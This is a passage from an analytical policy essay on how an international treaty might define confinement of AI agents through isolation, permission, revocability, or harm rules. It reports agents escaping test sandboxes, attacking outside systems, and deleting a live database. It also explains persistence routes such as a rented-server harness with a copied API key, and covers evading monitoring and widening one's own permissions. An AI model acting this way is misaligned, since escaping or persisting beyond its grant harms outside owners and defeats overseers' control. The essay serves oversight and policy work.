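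That threshold looks too low for a treaty. TechRadar tentatively gives the network boundary in OpenAI's July tests a 2, and the agents got through it. The sandbox as a whole would still have failed the rule on data theft, because the author scores its handling of credentials 0 or 1. But he had to guess most of the scores from public statements, and he found no information on resource limits or file access. The taxonomy's scores for 26 commercial products have a similar weakness, since nearly all of them come from documentation instead of hands-on tests.

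The taxonomy advises users to stack several products and take the highest score at each layer, but this works only when the products stand one behind another on the same route, so that an agent must get past the strongest of them. A sandbox might have no direct connection to the internet, which deserves a 4, but still be able to reach a package service that is separated from the internet by a filter of strength 2. The agent will take the easier route, so the network boundary as a whole deserves a 2. The right score is found by taking the highest barrier on each route and then the lowest of those results. An inspector therefore has to find every route, as Lampson's transitivity rule already required.

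A treaty could reasonably require a strength of 3 or 4 on every route during high-risk tests. This would address the complaint that "sandbox" has no specific meaning, but inspectors would need to be able to examine a rival's internal network closely.

### Realism and broken tasks

Isolation can make tests less informative. Agents that customers will use on the web must handle changing pages, slow servers and broken forms, and an offline copy contains few of these. Developers also lose a way to compare results, because public benchmarks for web search run on the live internet by default, according to Search Engine Journal. It reports that Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and taken others offline.

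Worse, a badly made offline test may encourage the behaviour that isolation is meant to contain. Anthropic observes that when a target is offline or a task has no solution, agents often look for other ways to finish, which makes them more likely to go beyond what the test allows. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. The evaluation at the centre of the incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Anthropic's remedy is to confirm before a run that the task can be solved in principle.

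Simulation partly addresses the worry about realism. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. It then tested the model in scenarios based partly on this summer's incidents. A second language model generated the result of every action, so no action touched a real system. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. An isolated test can therefore reveal a dangerous tendency, but it is harder to know whether a model that behaves well in such a simulation will also behave well on the real web, especially if the model can tell the two apart.

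Some tests will need the internet anyway. For these, Anthropic says it will work with outside evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop runs where the model acts outside its declared scope. An isolation rule could allow such tests as a second stage, after a model has passed the isolated ones. The safeguard would then be the declared scope and the people who enforce it, rather than isolation.

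### Agents as products

If the isolation definition applied in every case, it would rule out most of what companies sell as agents, including an assistant that looks up train times. Neither laboratory proposes this. Anthropic exempts customers who use models with safeguards from its new testing practices, and Search Engine Journal found no change to web access in Anthropic's products.

A defender of isolation can reply that the rule should apply only before release, much as biosafety law treats work in a closed laboratory differently from release into the environment. Released models come with protections that test models often lack. When OpenAI repeated the July evaluation, using ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If that result holds more widely, the case for strict isolation is much stronger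 for tests without safeguards than for products with them.

Much of laboratories' work with agents falls outside testing and sale. Their staff use unreleased models for daily work, and at least one case Anthropic reported in October arose in a researcher's ordinary use rather than an evaluation. Selected partners also receive Claude Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and in August Anthropic was still developing rules for these partners. A clause on "training and testing" would not cover either group, and a clause on "unreleased models" would not cover the partners if the model was already on sale in a safer form.

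A list of approved websites would not fully close the gap. If one of those sites fetches pages from elsewhere for its users, the agent can reach the whole internet through it, which is the transitivity problem again. Even on a site that fetches nothing, an agent may be able to read a page, post a comment or delete an account, and a list of addresses does not distinguish between these actions.

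## Confinement as acting only with permission

Under the permission definition, an agent is confined if it does only what someone entitled to give permission has allowed. The definition sets no limit on where the agent's weights are or what it can connect to.

### The definition in full

An action has four parts: an actor (the process that acts), an operation (such as reading, paying or deleting), a resource (such as a file, an account or a sum of money) and a time. A grant sets a range for each part, for example "the customer's agent may publish pages on this server until 31 December". The grant covers an action if all four parts fall within those ranges.

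A run R is confined if

for every action a in R* and every resource r that a uses or changes, some valid grant covers a's use of r

where:

- R* contains the agent's own actions and those of every process it started, directly or through another process;
- a grant is valid if the owner of r gave it, or if it came from someone who held a valid grant of at least the same scope, with the right to pass it on.

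One action can use resources that belong to different owners. To rent a server, the agent in the hosting example spends the customer's money and uses the hosting company's machine, so it needs permission from both. Nobody can grant permission they don't have, so if the hosting company lets the customer run one server, the customer cannot permit its agent to run two.

Suppose that the budget in that example is $100 and the server costs $20 a month:

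| Action | Grant from the customer | Grant from the outside owner | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an account | Implied by the request for a website | The hosting company's terms, if they admit agents | Yes, if the employee may accept terms for the customer |
| Receive a token | Follows from the account | The hosting company issues it | Yes |
| Rent a server | The budget | The rental contract | For five months, after which the bills exceed the budget |
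| Publish the site | The request itself | The rental contract | Yes |
| Schedule the nightly job | None stated, though the catalogue changes daily | The rental contract | Open to dispute |
| Copy the key to the rented server | None stated | The developer's terms, which may forbid sharing keys | Probably not |
| Call the model every night | None stated for the time after the task | The developer accepts the key | Only if the job and the copied key were covered |

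A run fails if it includes even one action not covered by permission, so this run probably fails when the agent copies the key. That result is sensible, since a security engineer would object to the same step. The customer could have prevented the failure by adding a sentence to the request that permitted a daily update with a separate key that expires after a year.

### Permission and authority

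Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the standard advice on how much to permit in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of least privilege, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. An agent that publishes a catalogue would get a key only for the site it publishes to, and no access to the customer's payroll. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, an opinion article, argues that companies should now apply this principle to agents, as they long have to people and software. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program with a fixed job, because an agent gets a new job with each request and chooses how to do it.

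An agent with carefully limited permissions can still cause effects beyond them. Mark Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) distinguishes permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which is what it can bring about, including through others. If Alice has no permission to write to a file, but Bob does and writes whatever she asks, then Alice has the authority to change the file. In July, OpenAI's agents had permission to call only an internal package service, but because that service could reach the internet, their authority extended much further.

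The permission definition has to cover authority, because otherwise an agent could escape it by starting another program to do the forbidden thing. But authority has no natural limit. If an agent publishes a price list and a competitor cuts its prices in response, the agent caused the cut in some sense, but nobody would want to require a grant for that. The formula covers only processes the agent started, which includes the nightly job and leaves out the competitor. Bob is a harder case. If he is a program that obeys every message, Alice is effectively using him as a tool, but the formula leaves out his actions if he was already running when she arrived. A treaty would therefore have to count the actions of any program that carries out an agent's instructions without making its own decision, whoever started it.

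### Enforcing permission during a run

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzes what a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and stopping it before a forbidden step. The monitor observes only what has happened so far in a single run. It can therefore enforce a rule only if each run can be judged without reference to other runs, and if every violation occurs at a definite step that nothing later can undo.

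The permission definition meets both conditions, since a run violates it at the first action the agent lacks permission for. Noninterference does not, because it compares what outsiders see in two runs. A rule that an agent must eventually shut down everything it starts also fails, because the agent might still do so later. A deadline would set a definite time at which the rule is broken, but a monitor that can only stop the agent still could not make it shut down a server.

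Schneider's conditions allow rules about the order of actions, which are important for agents. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. A list of allowed tools would have to include reading transactions and sending money, which would let the agent send any amount to anyone. Their Sapien system can instead require the agent to read the transactions first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them.

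Sapien uses a language model to write a policy for each task. That model sees only the user's request and the documentation of the tools, so a malicious web page cannot influence the initial policy. Ordinary software then compares each proposed tool call with the policy and refuses calls that do not fit. If the user asks for "the tasks on my to-do list", the initial policy allows only fetching the list, and Sapien writes the rest of it when the list arrives.

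Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies on two collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and the longer and more realistic Toolathlon. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and checked whether the policy would still permit any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. The results therefore measure the policies, with no help from the model's own resistance to attack:

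| Attacks ruled out | Sapien | List of allowed tools |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 93.2–95.2% | 82.7–86.8% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 64.6% | 32.4% |

Sapien made agents slightly less useful. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy, and on Toolathlon their success rate stayed within 4% of the rate without a policy. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it.

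About 75 of the 212 Toolathlon attacks remained possible, which is a lot for a system meant to enforce permission. The test was demanding, because the researchers chose attacks that misuse tools the task itself needs. In 84% of the attacks that remained possible, the harm lay in the meaning of what the agent wrote. In one, the attacker wanted to change a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation while the agent compiled interview feedback. The agent had permission to write the feedback file, and no simple check can establish that its contents are faithful. The system would likewise let an agent with permission to publish a catalogue put up a website with false prices.

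Tiffany and colleagues also assume that every tool call passes through Sapien. In the hosting example, Sapien could block the call that schedules the nightly job, but if it allowed that call, the job's later actions on the rented server would not pass through it. Broad tools are also hard to control. The researchers disabled a tool that ran arbitrary Python code, because a policy check cannot easily determine what a program will do, and they restricted another that ran commands. An agent that rents a server gains a similar ability to run code and commands there.

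### Who can give permission

A developer can permit an agent to use the model and the developer's own machines, and a user can permit it to read the user's files and spend the user's money, but neither can permit it to enter a stranger's computer. Criminal law follows roughly the same rule. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, requires its parties to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". The United Nations convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, uses almost the same words.

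Neither convention lists who can confer the right. The explanatory report to the Budapest Convention says that the right depends on the context and that authority may come from legislation, a court, a contract or consent. A state can therefore grant it too, for instance through a search warrant, but the country where a computer is located would probably not recognize another state's order to break into it.

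It is harder to decide who can give an agent permission to use an account on a website, because the user holds the account and the site owns the machines. American courts have faced this question in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where users agreed to an agent's visits and the site refused them. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access, and a similar Californian law.

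In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred the Comet assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", Courthouse News reported. According to Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform*, she relied on the 2016 ruling in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with the third party.

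On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned her order for a reason that had little to do with consent. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that much depended on which machines communicated. Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but on the evidence before the court only the user's browser contacted Amazon. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person". They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

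The court ruled only on the meaning of "access" and did not decide that a user's consent overrides a site's refusal. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its site through terms of service. According to FindLaw, Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

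Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint in which Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, and told customers that access by an unauthorised agent violated the terms they had accepted. In the latest ruling, from about 1 December, a federal judge dismissed part of the amended suit against Perplexity but let the claims about its assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

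The August reasoning fits agents on a user's own computer and may not fit others. If the harness runs on the developer's servers and contacts the shop directly, the developer looks much more like the party that gains access. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to examine what providers do to help their users and to hold providers responsible beyond some "currently invisible line". The same purchase could be lawful or unlawful for the developer depending on where the harness runs.

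The case shows that if a treaty used the permission definition, any website could put the agents that visit it in breach by editing its terms. Amazon owns its servers and has refused agents, so no valid grant covers a visit from Comet, and an assistant that compares kettle prices there would count as unconfined. Goldman has a similar worry about the law, that people will incur liability by accident if they do not check their permission to visit each site. The treaty's drafters could avoid this by counting only entry into accounts, files and systems that the owner has closed to the public as a breach of confinement, and leaving breaches of terms of service to the ordinary courts. They would still have to decide whether a shopper's password gives the shopper's agent permission to enter the account.

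### Proving who an agent acts for

A site that wants to admit some agents and refuse others has to recognise them. The Comet browser could have used a label to show Amazon that an agent was active, but did not. Amazon has the same complaint about Muse, according to Constantin, and says that third-party shopping agents should operate openly. Permission for "the customer's agent" means little if the site cannot distinguish that agent from the customer, or from a stranger's agent using a stolen password.

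Existing standards allow part of this. OAuth, a widely used system for giving software limited access to an account, has had an extension for delegation since 2020. Its tokens can name both the person who gave permission and the program currently acting for them. If one program passes the work to another, the token can list the whole chain. Under the specification, services should base their decisions on the person and the current actor, and treat the earlier links as information only. An inspector could use the chain to trace a grant back to its source, but the service would not have checked each link.

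In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST, through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, published a concept paper on applying such standards to AI agents in companies. It invited comments on how to delegate authority to an agent, how to tie an agent's identity to a person's, and how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Sapien tries to solve this last problem one task at a time. Covino and colleagues recommend a more public approach, in which policymakers support persistent, verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure.

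Identity also matters inside a group of agents. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software from Quadri's company, Veldt Labs, that keeps a trust score for each person, agent and service account. If an agent misbehaves, the software lowers the score of the agent that started it. This matches the permission definition, which counts the actions of everything an agent starts. A company that uses the software can tighten the platform's default rules but not loosen them, much as the holder of a grant cannot pass on more than it holds. However, Quadri assumes that the operator is trustworthy and holds the secret key that protects the records from tampering. This assumption is reasonable when a bank audits its own agents, but not when a state inspects a rival's agents.

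### A ready-made list of forbidden acts

Inspectors could avoid much of the argument about what was permitted by checking for a few acts that almost never are. Covino and colleagues list such acts in their question for AI companies about acts outside an authorised boundary. They also ask how many such acts the companies disclosed to a government, to the outsiders affected or to the public.

| Act on the list | Whose permission is missing |
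|---|---|
| Expanding or escaping a sandbox | Whoever runs the sandbox |
| Accessing a system without a grant of access | The system's owner |
| Obtaining credentials that nobody issued to it | Whoever issues the credentials |
| Evading or disabling monitoring | Whoever is responsible for the monitoring |
| Modifying its own permissions | Whoever set the permissions |

The last act is included because an agent that can widen its own permissions can make everything it does afterwards look authorised. Under the formal definition, the added permissions are invalid because nobody can grant more than they hold, but an inspector who read only the current settings would miss the change.

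The list is easier to apply than the full definition because an inspector rarely needs to know what the task was. It is also narrower, with no entry for spending beyond a budget or leaving things running. In the hosting example, the agent enters no closed system, evades no monitoring and copies a key it already had, so the run passes. Covino and colleagues present the listed acts only as examples, so a treaty could add others.

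### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent finds a working password on a public web page and uses it. Under the permission definition this is a breach, because permission must come from the owner, and leaving a password exposed does not grant it. The list gives the same answer, since nobody issued the password to the agent. But some owners publish passwords on purpose, such as those for demonstration accounts, and the login page may look the same in both cases. A workable rule would be to count a found password as a grant only if the owner has said that anyone may use it.

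A system with no password is a harder case. The explanatory report to the Budapest Convention treats access to a system that is open to the public as access with right, which includes an ordinary website. A company's database that somebody forgot to protect is open only by mistake. Both conventions also let a state limit the offence to access that breaches security measures, so entering that database could be a crime in one country and lawful in another. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's models have already got into outside systems, partly through weak passwords and services that required no login.

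The same article says that those models took the real systems for part of the exercise, whereas OpenAI's model appears to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle. This difference does not matter under the permission definition, because the evaluators had permitted attacks on the test's targets but had no power to permit attacks on computers that belonged to someone else. Criminal law is more complicated, because both conventions require intent and it is unclear whose intent would count. A treaty on confinement would do better to leave belief out of the definition and consider it, if at all, when deciding how serious a breach was. Evaluators can also reduce the risk by listing the permitted machines by address, which a monitor can check, instead of describing them as "the target company's systems".

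The most common case will be an instruction that does not mention the action at all. Tiffany and colleagues concede that a vague request produces a wide policy. If a user writes "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, Sapien permits a reply to either. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default, that a system should refuse anything not expressly allowed. Agents held strictly to that rule would be interrupted constantly. On Toolathlon, Sapien refused about two calls per task, and the agent found an acceptable alternative on its next attempt 84% of the time. If a company referred each refusal to a person instead, that person would face about two questions per task and would probably soon approve everything without reading it.

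A compromise would be to read silence as permission for ordinary steps that end with the task and use only what the principal has already provided. Anything that outlasts the task, costs more than the budget or puts a credential in a new place would need explicit permission. The agent in the hosting example could then have chosen the catalogue's layout itself, but would have had to ask the employee whether the page should update every night, and until what date.

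## Confinement as keeping everything an agent starts traceable and revocable

An employee who agrees to a nightly update cannot foresee everything it will do over the next year. This matters less under the revocability definition, because the agent may open accounts, rent servers and schedule jobs as long as people can trace each one to the agent and end it.

The case for this definition is that many of an agent's mistakes become serious only with time. A background program that costs its victims $50 an hour causes a loss of $200 if someone ends it after four hours, and $438,000 if it runs for a year. Like the custody definition, this one doesn't require anyone to judge the agent's intentions or instructions. It also lets customers keep using agents on the web, which isolation would prevent. Two states that would never agree about permissions might still agree that each must be able to switch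 off what its own companies have started.

The definition has a serious gap, because ending a process does not undo what it has done. An agent that deletes a stranger's database and leaves nothing running has no persistent resources, so it still counts as confined. Revocability therefore needs to be combined with a rule against certain acts, such as those Covino and colleagues list.

### Three measures

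For a given task, let P be the set of persistent resources that the agent created or obtained, directly or through processes it started. An inspector could measure three quantities:

listed share = |L| / |P|

revocable share = |V| / |P|

time to revoke = the largest t(r) for any resource r in P

where:

- |P| is the number of resources in P, and likewise for L and V;
- L is the part of P that appears on a list held by the responsible party;
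- V is the part of P that the responsible party can end with the logins and contractual rights it already has;
- t(r) is the time from the decision to end everything until r has actually stopped, and is infinite if nobody can end r.

The agent is confined if both shares are 100% and the time is below an agreed limit. The rule must also name the responsible party. In the hosting example, the customer is the natural choice, since it ordered the work.

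That example leaves six persistent resources: the account, its token, the rented server, the website, the nightly job and the copied key. The figures below are invented. In the first version, the customer makes no preparations. The harness's final message mentions only the server and the website. Nobody kept the token or a password, so the hosting company spends three days checking that the account belongs to the customer. The customer's contract entitles it to have its key cancelled within five minutes. In the second version, the harness records each resource as the agent creates it, and the customer keeps the login.

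| | No preparation | Resources recorded, login kept |
|---|---|---|
| Listed share | 2 of 6 (33%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Revocable share | 1 of 6 (17%), the key | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Time to revoke | 3 days, if someone remembers the key | 15 minutes |

In the second version the customer spends ten minutes closing the account and five more having the key cancelled. Closing the account ends the token, the server, the website and the job, along with anything else in the account that nobody has noticed. The most important entries on the list are therefore the ones that other entries depend on. The key has to be cancelled separately because deleting the server deletes only the agent's copy, and the developer will still accept the key from anyone else who has obtained it.

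The listed share is hard to measure because an inspector can't directly count the resources missing from the list. The inspector could estimate it by searching independently, for instance in hosting companies' records, and checking how many of the resources found are on the list. If the search finds 30 and the list includes 24 of them, the listed share is about 80%. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way. The estimate is probably too high if an agent has kept resources off the list by hiding them, because the inspector will also have trouble finding them.

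The time to revoke must be measured until the process has stopped, because a stop command can wrongly report success, as Claude Code's did. Speed matters even more if processes multiply. If each one starts another every six hours, one process becomes 16 within a day, and a person who ends them one at a time may never catch up. That person needs to cut off something all the processes depend on, most obviously access to the model.

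### Persistence without the weights

An agent can keep running after its task ends, even on a machine far too small to hold its model. It needs a harness, a file of notes on what it is doing, and an API key for the model. At intervals, the harness sends the notes to the model, carries out the actions in the reply, and adds the results to the notes. To the model's developer, these calls look like any other customer's, as do the nightly job's.

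Researchers who test for self-replication usually mean something else. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying a complete replica of itself, including the weights, on other machines without human supervision. In the latest result, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports the first test to combine autonomous hacking with copying everything a model needs to run. A harness that calls the original weights from a rented server is not a replica in this sense, and the developer has far more power over it:

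| | Harness elsewhere, calling the developer's model | Copy of the weights elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A small server, a key and money for each call | Chips with enough memory for the model |
| What the developer sees | Requests from a customer's account | Nothing, once the copy has left |
| Effect of cutting off model access | The harness gets no new instructions | None |
| What keeps running | Servers, accounts, bills and programs that do not need the model | Everything |

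Cutting off access stops whatever needs new output from the model, but not ordinary programs that the agent has already written. If the agent in the hosting example had written a short program to copy the stock list onto the page each night, cancelling the key would not have stopped it. A harness might also hold an account with a second AI company. Both companies would then have to cut off access, and neither could see the other's records.

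The machines an agent uses may belong to someone else. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that in July OpenAI's agents ran much of their attack from an unrelated company's servers. OpenAI could stop its models from responding, but that would not have removed anything the agents had left on those servers.

### Agents on users' machines and in their own accounts

Many people already run the harness themselves. The best-known harness of this kind is OpenClaw, open-source software that runs an agent on the user's own computer and calls a model in the cloud. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes such agents as long-lived systems that often have access to the user's files and credentials. It lists 31 such projects, including one for older phones and two for the ESP32, a cheap chip common in household gadgets. The paper includes no tests or user counts, so the list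 shows how little hardware a harness needs but not how common these agents are.

A user can stop such an agent quickly by switching off the computer. No company can do that remotely, although the company that supplies the model can refuse the agent's calls. Anything the agent has opened elsewhere stays open after it stops, and few private users are likely to keep a list of what it opened.

Services that sell directly to agents make such a list more necessary. Cloudflare says that under its April arrangement with Stripe, the agent chooses what it needs from a catalogue of services, and the user "needs no prior knowledge" of what is available. A user could therefore pay for a service they have never heard of. Every purchase passes through Stripe, which could in principle supply a complete list, but Cloudflare also invites any other platform with signed-in users to play the same role, which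 would spread the records across many companies.

Cloudflare's temporary accounts, which expire after an hour unless a person claims them, are the closest existing product to revocability by default. InfoQ (2026) notes that the expiry limits the risks from abandoned resources. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, a person who claims the account also takes over its databases and other resources. Claiming deals with a difficulty in the definition, which is that some things an agent creates, such as a shop's catalogue, should outlast the task. The person who claims the site knows that it exists and can delete it.

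The deadline also does not depend on the agent's cooperation, because the hosting company does the deleting. But Cloudflare supports only some of its products on temporary accounts, and when an account expires, that does not cancel a key an agent copied there from elsewhere.

New ways for agents to pay have mixed effects. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, reports that Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in August, with identity optional. The Chinese technology publication 爱范儿 (2026), in *AI终于能自己花钱了，曾让半个互联网崩溃的公司，给Agent做了个支付宝*, describes a main wallet that a person controls and a virtual wallet that caps what the agent can lose. When Cloudflare announced the wallets, users could only reserve a name, with payments to follow. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*, describes a related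 system that lets an agent pay a small fee each time it uses a service. That system has been in a closed trial in the United States since September.

When an agent pays per visit, it has no subscription to cancel, so there is less to revoke. However, if identification is optional, it is harder to trace a payment to a principal. A spending cap is also a poor substitute for a time limit, because $10 will keep a job that costs two cents a night running for 500 nights.

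### What the red lines cover

Scientists and legislators have already proposed limits on AI systems that spread or resist shutdown. In March 2024, scientists at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) proposed several "red lines", things no AI system should do or be able to do. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

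Whether this covers a harness on a rented server depends on what "system" means. If it means the model, an agent that starts a second harness has copied nothing. If it means the model together with its harness, the agent may well have created a new system of similar ability. This wider reading would also affect ordinary products. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a claim by the makers of Kimi K2.5 that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task, and each sub-agent might need a person's explicit approval and help. The narrower reading exempts both the sub-agents and the rented harness.

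Neither reading covers an ordinary program or an account. Another red line forbids actions that "unduly increase" a system's power and influence. This might apply to an agent that quietly accumulates servers, but an inspector would have trouble deciding when the increase became undue.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. It names dangers such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment but does not propose any specific red lines, including any on copies or spawned processes.

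The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, is much more specific. It would require a covered company to be able to stop running its model, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account and shut the technology down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after finding that a covered incident had occurred. The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year.

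In the hosting example, the developer could comply by blocking the customer's key. The bill has no provision for outside accounts or programs that an agent has started. The nightly job might count as an AI system under the bill, whose definition includes software that "operates autonomously through the utilization of" AI. But the duties fall on the large company that offers the model, and the bill gives that company no power over a hosting company's machines.

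The bill comes closest to revocability in the steps a company must take after an emergency order. The company must preserve the weights and its operating records, and notify operators and users as far as practicable. The records could help trace what an agent started, and customers who received the notice could look for whatever their agents had left behind. The company must take these steps "as soon as practicable", so the bill sets no maximum time to revoke.

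| Text | Copies of the model | A harness elsewhere that calls the model | Programs and accounts left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement | Yes | Only if "system" includes the harness | Perhaps, if they unduly increase the system's power |
| Global Call | No specific line | No specific line | No specific line |
| Kill Switch Act | Unauthorised access to its own weights can count as loss of control | The developer must be able to cut off its access | No |

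It is doubtful whether the bill would have applied to the July break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test with an unreleased model. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so the exemption arguably ended when the agents got out. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", which leaves OpenAI a reasonable defence. On 26 November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu hoped Congress would pass it before the session ended.

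Critics doubt that a switch would work. Semafor raises the possibility that a model could copy itself across the internet or disable the switch. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to deal with cyber intrusions immediately. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum. That is a risk for revocability, because a company that only has to be able to switch off its model has little reason to list what its agents have started.

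### Counting agents that split and merge

It can be hard to tell which agent a resource should be traced to. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which work with agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the change. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or as 18, not including the other companies' agents.

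The number of agents hardly matters for the revocability definition, because the lasting effect was a change to the network's settings. If someone had listed that change, the user could probably have reversed it in minutes. An inspector can therefore count resources without deciding how many agents there were.

The inspector still has to know who is responsible for each resource. Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean a link from each action to a human principal, and compare it to the checks banks make on their customers. They argue that the law will also need "thick" identity, which distinguishes agents by their goals, so that courts can reward and punish agents directly. A confinement treaty could probably do without thick identity, since it would hold states and companies to account.

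Responsibility is harder to assign when agents share resources. If agents working for two customers jointly rent a server, each customer may assume that the other will cancel the rental. A treaty could require one responsible party for every resource, much as a single state registers each object launched into space.

Splitting also defeats any limit that applies per agent. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) discusses an AI that can divide and merge at will. If every copy gets a full share of some good, the AI can get more by dividing just before the shares are handed out. Schwitzgebel was concerned with votes and welfare, but per-agent spending caps have the same weakness. IT-Administrator's *Cloudflare lässt die KI-Agenten los* compares Stripe's default limit of $100 a month per provider to a safety net made of paper, partly because a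 user may run several agents at once. If the limit applied to each agent, ten agents could spend $1,000 a month with one provider. A limit per principal avoids this if the principal cannot split as easily as the agent.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a registered company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, and the law would treat an act as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. A register of A-corps and their property would come close to the list that revocability requires, but an agent without a certificate could still leave a program running on somebody else's server. The proposal also relies on AI managers having strong incentives to guard the company's resources, which could give them a reason to resist an owner who wanted to close it. A treaty that used A-corps would have to let the owner shut one down, along with everything it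 holds, without the managers' certificate.

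## The case for regulating harm or capability instead of a boundary

Each of the four definitions draws a line around an agent and treats crossing it as the failure. Two other approaches would leave that line out of a treaty. Under a results rule, states would be responsible for the damage that their companies' agents do abroad, whether or not the agents had permission. Under a capability rule, nobody would be allowed to build a system able to break out, so a promise to confine one would be unnecessary.

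### Harm done with permission

An agent's permissions are often a poor guide to whether it does harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an American non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI, warns that an agent with legitimate access can accumulate data, credentials and influence through steps that are each permitted. Another agent might enter a closed system, change nothing and leave. Under the permission definition, only the second agent has broken confinement, even though it did no harm.

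The best evidence on how ordinary work goes wrong comes from Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds reported incidents offline and tests whether the reported cause produces the harm. From 253 reports, the researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents.

Almost every replication has a matched control, a copy that lacks only the blamed cause. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and the report blamed the fact that development work and the live site shared that database. In the replication, the software's tests use the live database, and in the control they use a temporary one. Ordinary code then checks whether the live records are gone. The researchers ran five current models three times in each version and estimated

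effect of the hazard = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

Across the five models, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. GPT-5.6-luna, for instance, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and in 1 of 549 without it, an effect of about 18 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications. This figure includes many that current models did not reproduce in the main runs:

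| When the harm first occurred | Replications |
|---|---|
| In the main runs, with at least one of the five current models | 57 |
| Afterwards, with older or weaker models and no other change | 23 |
| In later rounds of diagnosis and repair | 16 |
| Never | 12 |

The rate for current models in the main runs is therefore 53%, which is still high for mistakes that the press had already described.

Of the incidents the researchers studied, 72 had caused harm in real use, and 62 of these involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. In one replication, two commercial coding agents copied files that were only placeholders for data stored in Apple's iCloud, then deleted the originals. They made this mistake in all six runs because the placeholders passed the user's own check. Every step could have been within the agents' permissions.

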